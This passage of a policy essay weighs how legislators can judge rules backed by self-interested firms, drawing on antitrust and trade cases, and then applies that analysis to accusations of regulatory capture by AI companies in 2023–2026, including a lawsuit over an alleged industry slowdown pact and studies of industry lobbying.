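| Large packers, 1906 | Public trust and costs for small rivals | Probably, for some years | Federal investigators' report |

Only the insurers' support was, by itself, strong evidence for the rule. A ban on CFCs would have created a market for DuPont's substitutes even if CFCs had been harmless, so a legislator in 1987 needed the measurements from Antarctica to know that the treaty was worth having. DuPont's support was still useful because the company expected to make and sell the substitutes, and so had a good idea whether industry could produce them. Its public commitment to do so made a phase-out look practical. When the industry conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years, it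 removed one of the main objections to a ban.

Maxwell and Briscoe advised regulators and environmental groups to look for companies that would gain from a useful rule and recruit them as allies, since companies in an industry seldom have the same interests. The advice is sensible when the regulator already has good evidence that the rule is useful. Without that evidence, the same search is also a quick way to find people who will supply a convenient reason for a bad rule.

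These cases show that self-interested firms can back good rules, but not how often they do. The rules that turned out well are easy to find because people still write about them. Suppose firms backed 200 rules for their own profit, and 20 of them served the public well. A defender of business could fill a chapter with the successes, and a critic could fill several with failures like the ethanol mandate, but readers couldn't learn the proportion from either.

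Perlman's study is stronger evidence than the chosen cases because she examined a large body of standards in one industry without selecting them by outcome. But she measured how companies' interests affected the standards, not whether the public was better off under them. To learn how often self-interested support goes with a good rule, researchers would have to list every rule an industry backed in a given period, before they knew the results, and then evaluate each one. They would also have to include failed proposals, or the count would miss useful rules that companies supported but Congress rejected.

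## How courts treat the motives behind a rule

Judges have to decide whether motive matters when a company sues a rival for lobbying, when a business asks them to strike down a law that protects its competitors, and when a country complains that another's taxes shut out its exports. Their answers differ, partly because a wrong decision causes different harm in each case.

### Lobbying for a law that hurts a rival

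The leading American case on lobbying arose from a later stage of the fight over truck weights that Stigler studied. In 1951 Pennsylvania's legislature considered a bill to let trucks carry heavier loads. The railways hired a public relations firm to campaign against the truckers, and the governor vetoed the bill. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association then sued 24 railways under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade.

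The trial judge found that the railways' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. He also found their campaign deceptive, because their public relations firm had written material that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups. The truckers had used the same technique, but he excused them because they mostly wanted laws that would help their own business rather than harm the railways.

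In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this distinction and ruled for the railways. Justice Hugo Black wrote that people's right to tell their representatives which laws they want cannot depend on their intent. People often seek laws that will help them and hurt their competitors, and he thought they probably supply much of the information that governments act on. Barring them from speaking would "deprive the government of a valuable source of information".

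Black accepted the finding about the railways' purpose only because it did not affect the result. He noted in a footnote that the only evidence for it was that the railways had sought laws that could damage the truckers. The trial judge had inferred the motive from the likely effect of the laws, then counted it against the railways as if it were a separate fact. Critics of a company's lobbying can easily do the same.

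Four years later, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of plotting to drive small mines out of business. The union and the large companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for miners whose employers sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, and small mines found that wage harder to pay. The Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even when the parties intend to eliminate competition. But it held that the union could be liable if it had privately agreed with the large companies to impose their wage scale on the small ones. The alleged motive was the same in both situations, so the result depended on whether the government or a private agreement had imposed the wage.

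Noerr left an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when a lawsuit falls within that exception. Columbia and other film studios had sued a Palm Springs resort hotel for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to its guests. The studios lost, but the Court rejected the hotel's claim that the suit was a sham because the studios had had a reasonable case.

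Under the test in that decision, a judge first asks whether the lawsuit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win. The judge may consider motive only if the suit was baseless, and then asks whether the litigant was using the lawsuit itself, with its cost and delay, to harm a competitor. A company that sues purely out of malice is therefore protected if its claim is reasonable.

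The test is harder to apply to lobbying. A lawsuit can be baseless because the law already determines who should win, but a legislature is free to grant almost any request. Judges therefore have less opportunity to consider a lobbyist's motive.

Courts have also not settled what happens when a company lies to the government. In *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2025), opponents of the drug company Merck told the Supreme Court that it had expressly left this question open and that the appeals courts disagreed about it. The brief was written to persuade the Court to take the case, but the Court did decline in 1993 to decide the effect of a litigant's fraud.

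### The suit over the AI slowdown

Competitors are not protected in everything they do just because they hope to influence the government. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. Many states and cities routinely turned that code into law, but the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable, because the association's members were private parties, some with a financial interest in limiting competition. Two years later, the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted legislation, but they restrained trade to get it, whereas in *Noerr* any restraint would have come from the law itself.

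The distinction matters for a lawsuit that followed Amodei's essay on slowing AI development. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies endorsed his proposals. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

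They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This was probably the petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Under Noerr, signing a petition to the government is not an antitrust violation. But a footnote in Pennington lets a judge admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct, so the July statement could still be used as evidence.

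The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They therefore concede most of what Noerr would protect, and the main remaining question is whether the companies made an agreement with one another. Amodei's essay makes that harder to answer because he was addressing his rivals and the government at once. He wanted the industry to cooperate, and he asked the government to mediate or at least to waive antitrust law for some safety conversations.

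The companies can argue that they were all calling for government help, and that praising an essay does not commit anyone to anything. The subscribers can point to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. If the companies did agree to hold back, a later law would not necessarily excuse them. *What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a chapter on the Noerr doctrine, explains that the doctrine does not retroactively protect anticompetitive conduct that came before the government's approval.

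The case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, and no judge had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Press coverage up to then mentions no Noerr defence, which defendants usually raise in a motion to dismiss.

Antitrust law disregards companies' bad motives when they lobby, and it may also disregard their good intentions if a judge finds that they made an agreement with each other. In June, before the suit, Felstead (2026) explained why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the justification, and a joint pause in developing products looks like such an agreement. Even a court that weighed benefits might refuse to count safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers'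 association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Felstead thought that a company pausing on its own carried little antitrust risk, that a formal pact carried the most, and that separate contracts with a shared auditor fell in between. He pointed out that a law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability would largely remove that risk, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Under Noerr, the companies may lobby for such a law together.

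AI companies have also asked to be exempted from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials deciding whether to grant an exemption may consider motive in a way that a judge hearing a lobbying case may not. They still need to know what the exemption would allow, because even a sincere company could misuse a broad one.

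The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly objected to the exemption without discussing anyone's sincerity. They preferred guidance from the enforcement agencies, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a plan is likely to draw a lawsuit. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This argument is better than Ferguson's because it applies even if everyone at the companies is sincere.

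### Whether a protective law is valid

A business harmed by a law may argue that the law's real purpose was to enrich someone else. American judges rarely accept this argument. For most economic laws, they ask only whether the law is rationally connected to some legitimate purpose.

In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in plastic containers that could not be returned or refilled, but allowed throwaway paper cartons. The stated aims were to reduce waste and save energy. A trial judge found that the real aim was to help parts of the state's dairy and pulpwood industries at the expense of other dairies and the plastics industry. Minnesota's highest court instead accepted that the purpose was environmental, but it still struck the law down because it thought the ban would not help the environment.

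The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981). It accepted the environmental purpose as genuine, and said judges should do so unless the circumstances show that it could not have been a goal of the law. The challengers then had to show that no legislator could reasonably have believed the facts behind the ban. They had produced good evidence that paper cartons took more energy to make than plastic ones, but the state had evidence too. The Court upheld the ban, though it conceded that the ban might not be "a sensible means of conserving energy".

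Motive would have mattered more if the ban had discriminated against businesses from other states, because the Constitution limits a state's power to favour its own. The Court found that the ban did not discriminate. Minnesota dairies also had to give up plastic, and several of the companies challenging the law were from Minnesota. Justice Lewis Powell thought the state's court should first have decided whether the legislature had intended to protect local industry.

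Federal appeals courts have disagreed about what to do when the only plausible reason for a law is to protect an industry from competition. Several states let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), casket sellers challenged Tennessee's version, which required up to two years of training, much of it unrelated to selling caskets. The state said the law protected public health and grieving customers. The judges noted that it did not stop funeral directors from selling flimsy caskets, and that funeral homes charged much more for caskets than independent shops did. They struck the law down, concluding that it closely fitted the aim of protecting funeral directors and fitted no other.

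Two years later, in *Powers v. Harris* (2004), another appeals court upheld a similar law in Oklahoma. It held that protecting an in-state industry is a legitimate purpose unless a specific federal law or constitutional provision forbids it. The judges reasoned that legislatures often grant such favours, and that voters who dislike them can elect someone else. One judge agreed with the result only because he thought the law might protect consumers.

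The monks of St. Joseph Abbey in Louisiana started selling plain wooden caskets after Hurricane Katrina ruined the timber they used to sell. The state's funeral board ordered them to stop. Louisiana did not require a casket for burial and set no standards for building one, so it was unclear what a funeral director's training would add. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a third appeals court ruled for the monks. It held that favouring an industry is not a legitimate purpose by itself, but that a state may favour one if the law also has a plausible public benefit.

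In the Tennessee and Louisiana cases, the judges tested each public reason for the law against its text and the way casket sales worked. When those reasons failed, the remaining explanation was that the law protected funeral directors from competition. The judges did not need proof of what legislators were thinking. Proof that funeral directors had lobbied for the law would have been much less informative, because they might equally have lobbied for a law that kept diseased bodies out of the water supply.

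### Reading purpose from design

Trade judges have stated this method explicitly. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country tax alcohol as heavily as it likes, but not in a way that protects its own producers. Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan, far more lightly than whisky, brandy and vodka. The European Community, Canada and the United States complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body decided the case, *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II*, in 1996.

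In a 1996 ruling on Japan's liquor taxes, the WTO's Appellate Body considered vodka so similar to shochu that any extra tax on imported vodka broke the rules, whatever its purpose. For drinks that merely competed with shochu, such as whisky, it asked whether the tax difference was more than trivial and whether Japan applied it so as to protect domestic production. The judges said they did not need to sort through legislators' many reasons, because they could usually identify protection from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure. They treated the size of the tax gap as evidence of protection, and noted that import duties kept foreign shochu from benefiting much from the low rate.

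A later case shows the method in more detail. Chile taxed spirits with up to 35 percent alcohol at 27 percent of their price. The rate rose by four points for each additional degree of alcohol, reaching 47 percent for spirits above 39 degrees.

| Alcohol content | Tax rate |
|---|---|
| 35 percent or less | 27 percent |
| 36 percent | 31 percent |
| 37 percent | 35 percent |
| 38 percent | 39 percent |
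| 39 percent | 43 percent |
| Above 39 percent | 47 percent |

About three-quarters of Chilean production was in the bottom band, and about 95 percent of imports were in the top one. Chile said that the tax was meant partly to discourage drinking. But a drink of 20 percent alcohol was taxed at the same rate as one of 35 percent, while the next four or five degrees added 20 percentage points to the rate. A government concerned only about strong drink would have had little reason to put the whole increase in that narrow range. In December 1999 the Appellate Body ruled against Chile, explaining that it could not look into legislators' minds but could consider the purposes expressed in the law. Bentham had also argued for leaving hidden motives out of a debate because no one can see into another person's mind.

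A rule's design can also be misleading evidence of motive. A strange threshold may be a compromise between two committees, or it may make a tax easier to collect. The WTO can tolerate some mistakes of this kind because a country that loses has to change its tax but pays no damages for the past. But a railway that lost an antitrust case over its lobbying would have had to pay three times the truckers' losses, and other companies might then have been afraid to speak to legislators.

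### What a legislator can borrow from the courts

A legislator can follow the same order as the judges in the casket cases, first checking whether a rule would achieve what its sponsors say and considering their interests if that explanation fails. But she should set a higher standard than the Supreme Court set for lawsuits in 1993. The film studios' claim in that case was wrong but not baseless, and she needs to know whether a rule is probably good.

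She can also infer a bill's purpose from its design, as the Appellate Body did. She might write down the bill's stated aim, sketch the simplest rule that would achieve it, and compare that rule with the bill. In Chile's case, the simplest rule would have been a tax rate that rose steadily with alcohol content. The sponsors should explain any difference that helps a particular company. Unlike a judge, she can test their explanation by proposing the simpler rule as an amendment.

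Judges accept thin justifications for economic laws because elected legislators are supposed to make policy and voters can replace them. That is no reason for legislators themselves to accept thin justifications. When the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's milk container ban, it decided only that the state was allowed to pass it, and a Minnesotan who thought the ban wasted energy could still reasonably vote against the legislators responsible. The plastics companies challenging the ban had to show that nobody could reasonably believe it would work, but a legislator considering a new rule can ask its supporters to show that it will.

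Similarly, a company that cites Noerr shows only that its lobbying was legal. The justices called the railways' disguised publicity reprehensible but disregarded it because the Sherman Act covers restraints of trade, not honesty in politics. A legislator can take it into account. If she learns that a railway's publicist wrote the letters she received from several apparently independent groups, she should treat them as coming from one interested source and recheck any claim about trucks that she believed because so many people seemed to agree on it.

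## AI companies' interests in AI safety law

Legislators considering AI safety bills are in much the same position as Pennsylvania's legislators were with the railways and truckers in 1951. Many of the best-informed witnesses work for or invest in companies that a bill would help or hurt, and so do many of the people who warn legislators about the other witnesses' motives.

### The accusation, from 2023 to 2026

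In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI could do terrible harm, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the state protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms aimed at the biggest banks left them bigger.

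The suspicion was reasonable, because a licence controls who can enter a market, and Stigler gave this more weight than any other favour an industry can get from regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a rush of state bills that he said were damaging startups. In 2026 the dispute spread to antitrust law, with the subscribers' lawsuit over the slowdown and the Trump administration's charge of "moat-digging".

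R Street, a free-market think tank, makes the strongest version of the argument, because it holds even if everyone who fears AI is sincere. Voters are already worried. In a Pew survey, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25 percent said the same of its benefits. The leading companies also have a reason to want protection. Five or six have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023 after adjusting for quality. A company facing that much competition could gain a great deal from a rule that burdened its smaller competitors more. It already has lobbyists, and legislators need its engineers to explain the technology. Safety advocates supply a public justification for the rule, so the company risks little politically by asking for it.

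*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, makes the same charge against large technology companies in general. It argues that those that are quick to call for regulation often help write it, and so "convert public fears into private moats".

These arguments establish a motive and an opportunity, but R Street does not name a clause that a leading AI company obtained and that kept a competitor out. Some of the proposals it criticises, such as a national pause on building data centres, would hurt the largest companies most. R Street would prefer to leave the rules to insurers and private standard-setters, which it thinks are harder to capture because they compete with each other. They may be harder to capture, but the steel conduit makers who recruited voters to a fire-safety association showed that an industry can capture a private body too.

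### The replies

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, argued that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. It pointed out that challengers to the leading companies were also asking the government to step in. A company trying to catch up has little reason to want rules that protect the leaders. It may hope that a rule will slow them down, but it is unlikely to support one mainly to keep newcomers out.

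The leading companies have also often argued for less regulation. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the newness of the science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes this letter and a similar plea by OpenAI from 2023. If these companies had mainly wanted a barrier to entry, a prescriptive law would have suited them. This counters the charge that they want as much regulation as possible, but they could still want a particular kind.

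Amodei said in December 2026 that critics misapply the idea of capture. He has a point under the narrow definition of capture, because the law he wants has not passed. But critics could still object, without using the word "capture", that the law would make Anthropic money.

Critics who think Anthropic seeks laws that serve its business disagree about which laws those are. Sacks thought the company wanted too much regulation. In October 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill had put the company on the defensive, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) said it read like business interests winning out over safety. Sacks and Hashim both assume that Anthropic wants money, but that motive could equally explain a strict bill or a weak one.

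Amodei answered the critics who think Anthropic wants weak laws in a post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report, translated on 7 December. He wrote that Anthropic would support five measures:

- risk assessments by the companies themselves
- compulsory tests and audits
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI
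- a way to delay or stop releases on safety grounds

He also wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. He said Anthropic had always sought the strictest rules that could realistically pass, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for that. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a letter from the previous week that set out the five proposals, and said they had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

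The account of Anthropic's past strategy depends on Amodei's word. His promise is more useful because outsiders can compare it with the bills the company supports and the amendments it requests in 2027.

### What each party gains from which rule

The firms with a stake in AI safety law want different things. The table lists the most obvious gains and losses for four groups.

| Party | Would gain from | Would lose from |
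|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Duties they already meet, and one federal rule in place of many state rules | Delayed releases and liability for harm |
| Makers of open models, such as IBM | Exemptions for open models | Duties to monitor or withdraw a model after its release |
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | More companies training larger models | Export controls and limits on computing power |
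| Investors in startups, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Cheap open models and few fixed costs | Licences and duties that cost every company the same |

#### Frontier developers

A former congressional staff member interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described one of the frontier developers' motives. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This fits some of Amodei's five measures, which Anthropic had already adopted. It does not show that those measures are bad, since a company that believes in a safeguard would probably adopt it before asking others to do the same.

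The effect of a waiting period on competition depends on its wording. Suppose the leading company finishes a model in January and its closest rival finishes an equally good one in April. If companies must wait two months after finishing any model before releasing it, they release in March and June, and the leader keeps its three-month advantage. If the wait applies only to models more capable than any already on sale, the leader still releases in March but the rival can release in April, so the advantage shrinks to one month. A leader that cared only about its position would want the first version. A legislator could ask Anthropic which version it supports, and why.

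A leader of a frontier developer may also support both strict and light regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the company's November 2026 call for limits on superintelligence. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists him with Andreessen Horowitz and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as backers of election spending to promote "industry-friendly policies". He could want a few strict limits on the most capable systems and light rules for everything else, in which case either activity alone would give a misleading picture of his views.

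#### Makers of open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot shut it down. A law that required developers to be able to shut down their models could in effect forbid open releases, so makers of open models have an unusually strong interest in exemptions.

Yew and Judge describe two attempts to get exemptions for open-source AI. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts openly licensed systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk uses. In 2024 the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California for exceptions for open models throughout SB 1047.

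An exemption for open models needs a definition of "open", and companies have an interest in a loose one. Meta called its Llama models open-source, although others disputed the label. Some of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to widen the European exemption and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counted as advanced.

#### Chip sellers

Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, so export controls cost it money directly. After the United States restricted sales of one of its chips to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter. Anthropic supports such controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. He also suggested that Amodei thought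 AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

Huang and Amodei each had a commercial reason for his position, but those reasons don't help much in judging whether the controls slow China's military use of AI, or what downsides they have. The answers depend on how many chips get through anyway and what Chinese manufacturers can make instead.

#### Investors

Andreessen's firm owns shares in many young AI companies. A fixed yearly cost would fall on each of them. Many also build their products on open models that they did not have to pay to train, so a law that made developers less willing to release open models would hurt these companies even if it exempted them. An investor might therefore oppose a rule that applies only to the largest companies. Andreessen is in a position to know how a law would harm startups, but he would also profit from exaggerating that harm.

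Anthropic has paid for politics too. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### Whom the laws cover

The claim that safety law protects the leading companies depends partly on the law's thresholds, which legislators can check. The laws below measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Law | Models covered | Revenue threshold |
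|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general models | More than 10²⁵ operations | None |

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects few companies. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 69 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost roughly $140 million. A startup that spends less than that on training its largest model has no obligations under the Californian law. One that spends more but earns less than $500 million a year has to report serious incidents and publish some information about its models, but not a full safety framework.

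Published estimates of the cost of complying are few and rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked several AI models how long a company would need to comply with an early version of the New York bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that would be subject to the full duties. Estimates from AI models are weak evidence, but even a cost ten times higher would be only about 1.1 percent of that company's revenue.

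The American laws do little to keep small companies out of the market. They burden the companies that critics accuse of seeking them, and they give a company just below the revenue threshold an advantage over one just above it.

The critics have a stronger case in Europe. By the same calculation, a startup could cross the European threshold by spending about $14 million on computing, even with no revenue. The European Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, can also apply to small companies. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that a small business with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. Researchers behind the official study that supplied its figures objected that most of this was the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which many businesses would not need to do. Even so, such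 a cost is a much heavier burden for a small firm than for a large one.

A fixed computing threshold will also cover more companies over time. If chips become three times cheaper to run, the cost of reaching the American threshold falls from $140 million to about $47 million. Legislators who want to exempt small developers need to update the threshold or rely on the revenue test.

Future laws may be harder on newcomers than the current ones. Publishing a safety framework is cheap, but Amodei's proposals would also require audits, resident evaluators and delays. If an evaluation costs $5 million for each model, a company earning $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on each one, while a company earning $50 million would spend 10%. A revenue threshold would remove most of that burden, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model. Erickson's complaint about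 fixed costs therefore applies better to Anthropic's current proposals than to the laws already in force.

### What researchers have found

#### Whether companies push for more regulation or less

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general AI models. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table shows how many interviews included each of the most common answers.

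| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that companies had no reason yet to protect themselves from competitors because they had not sold their products successfully, though they since have. Another thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

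The numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much influence companies gained through it. Leaving out company employees made it easier for people to speak freely, but also excluded those who knew most about why companies take their positions.

Birhane and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in 2026 and called on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, officials moving to jobs in industry, and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that served to justify capture, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

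All 11 types of argument on their list are for weaker, later or voluntary rules. If Andreessen's theory were right, companies would exaggerate AI's dangers to get strict rules, but that argument is not on the list. Its absence is evidence against the theory, though weaker than it looks, because the researchers were looking for ways industry undermines regulation.

Birhane and colleagues' figures also depend heavily on which articles they read and who read them. They found lobbying in 40 percent of 25 articles from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3 percent of 75 Reuters articles that they chose by a systematic search. Two people labelled each article independently. They agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The final labels included at least one mechanism of capture for 89 of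 the 100 articles, so the method can do little to distinguish captured policies from others. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how often capture occurs.

#### Safety research as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge explain how a company can use safety work to resist regulation. It first promises to test its models and to add safeguards if they reach certain levels of capability. It describes the tests as rigorous, so the promise looks sufficient, but it also describes the science of testing as young, so a law looks premature. The government then funds more research into testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible.

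Their evidence is a close reading of what companies and governments have published, so it shows that companies make these arguments but not how many laws the arguments stopped. They also acknowledge that the companies' safeguards may work. A company can test its models sincerely and well and still use the tests as a reason to avoid inspection. As with the boiler maker, a legislator can accept the test results and reject the conclusion that nobody else needs to check them.

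Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) raises the opposite concern. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, he argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. *Law Proofing the Future* cites him for three features that make the industry vulnerable: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources.

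These features would help a company that wanted weak rules as much as one that wanted strict rules for its competitors. Metcalf therefore gives legislators a reason to be careful with every AI safety bill, whichever kind of rules they expect companies to seek.

#### Evidence in public comments

An industry can capture a regulator by supplying so much technical material that officials come to see the subject as the industry does. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies do this in the written comments that American agencies invite on their plans. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals or requests for information about AI, each of which had led to some government response. Removing short comments, mass mailings and attachments left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters,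 adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times as many |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, although about half of their comments cited it at least once. Just 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and only 10 of these were businesses. But 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

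Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. The finding is useful because many people expected otherwise, but it covers only one channel of influence. A company that can meet an official in private has less need to cite sources in its public comment. Trade associations also cited laws about three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the formal evidence to their associations. Citation counts also don't measure whether the comments were accurate.

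### Reverse regulatory capture

If people distrust rules that large companies want, a company can attack a rule it dislikes by saying that large companies want it. Some writers on AI policy call this reverse regulatory capture, in which an industry interest uses the accusation of capture to stop regulation that would have served the public. It is a version of Bentham's warning about the harbour, except that here a critic steers the public away from a good rule by saying that a bad man supports it.

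The accusation of regulatory capture is attractive because it lets a wealthy investor speak for small businesses and against corporate power. It is also easy to make, since some large company has nearly always said something in favour of a rule. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some of those who make it, and listed Andreessen among those whose accusations seem to serve their own interests.

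That is a reason to check Andreessen's accusation, but not to reject it. If an investor would call any rule on AI capture, whether the rule was good or bad, his accusation is as uninformative as Firm A's support. But if he adds that a particular clause would cost each startup $2 million, legislators can check that claim.

The idea of reverse capture can be abused in the same way. A company that does want regulation to shield it from competition could dismiss every complaint from its competitors as an attempt to protect their investors' money. Each side can keep attributing the other's arguments to self-interest without addressing the bill itself.

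Legislators can avoid this by applying the same tests to both sides. One test is to offer an amendment that removes the harm a party complains about. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which no ordinary startup could afford, yet Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The firm argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing the open models that startups use. That may have been a good argument, but it is different from the claim that compliance costs would crush small developers. Legislators could test Anthropic the same way as the boiler maker, by offering an amendment that would have the state pay for smaller developers' audits.

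They can also look at what people said before they had money at stake. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic, so he probably did not invent his concern to sell its products. But the experiments on self-serving bias suggest that this does not make him a reliable judge of a clause that affects those products.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objection

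In late 2026 two rivals began to argue over how to measure AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, and that a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

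On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely pieces. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which falls as models get better.

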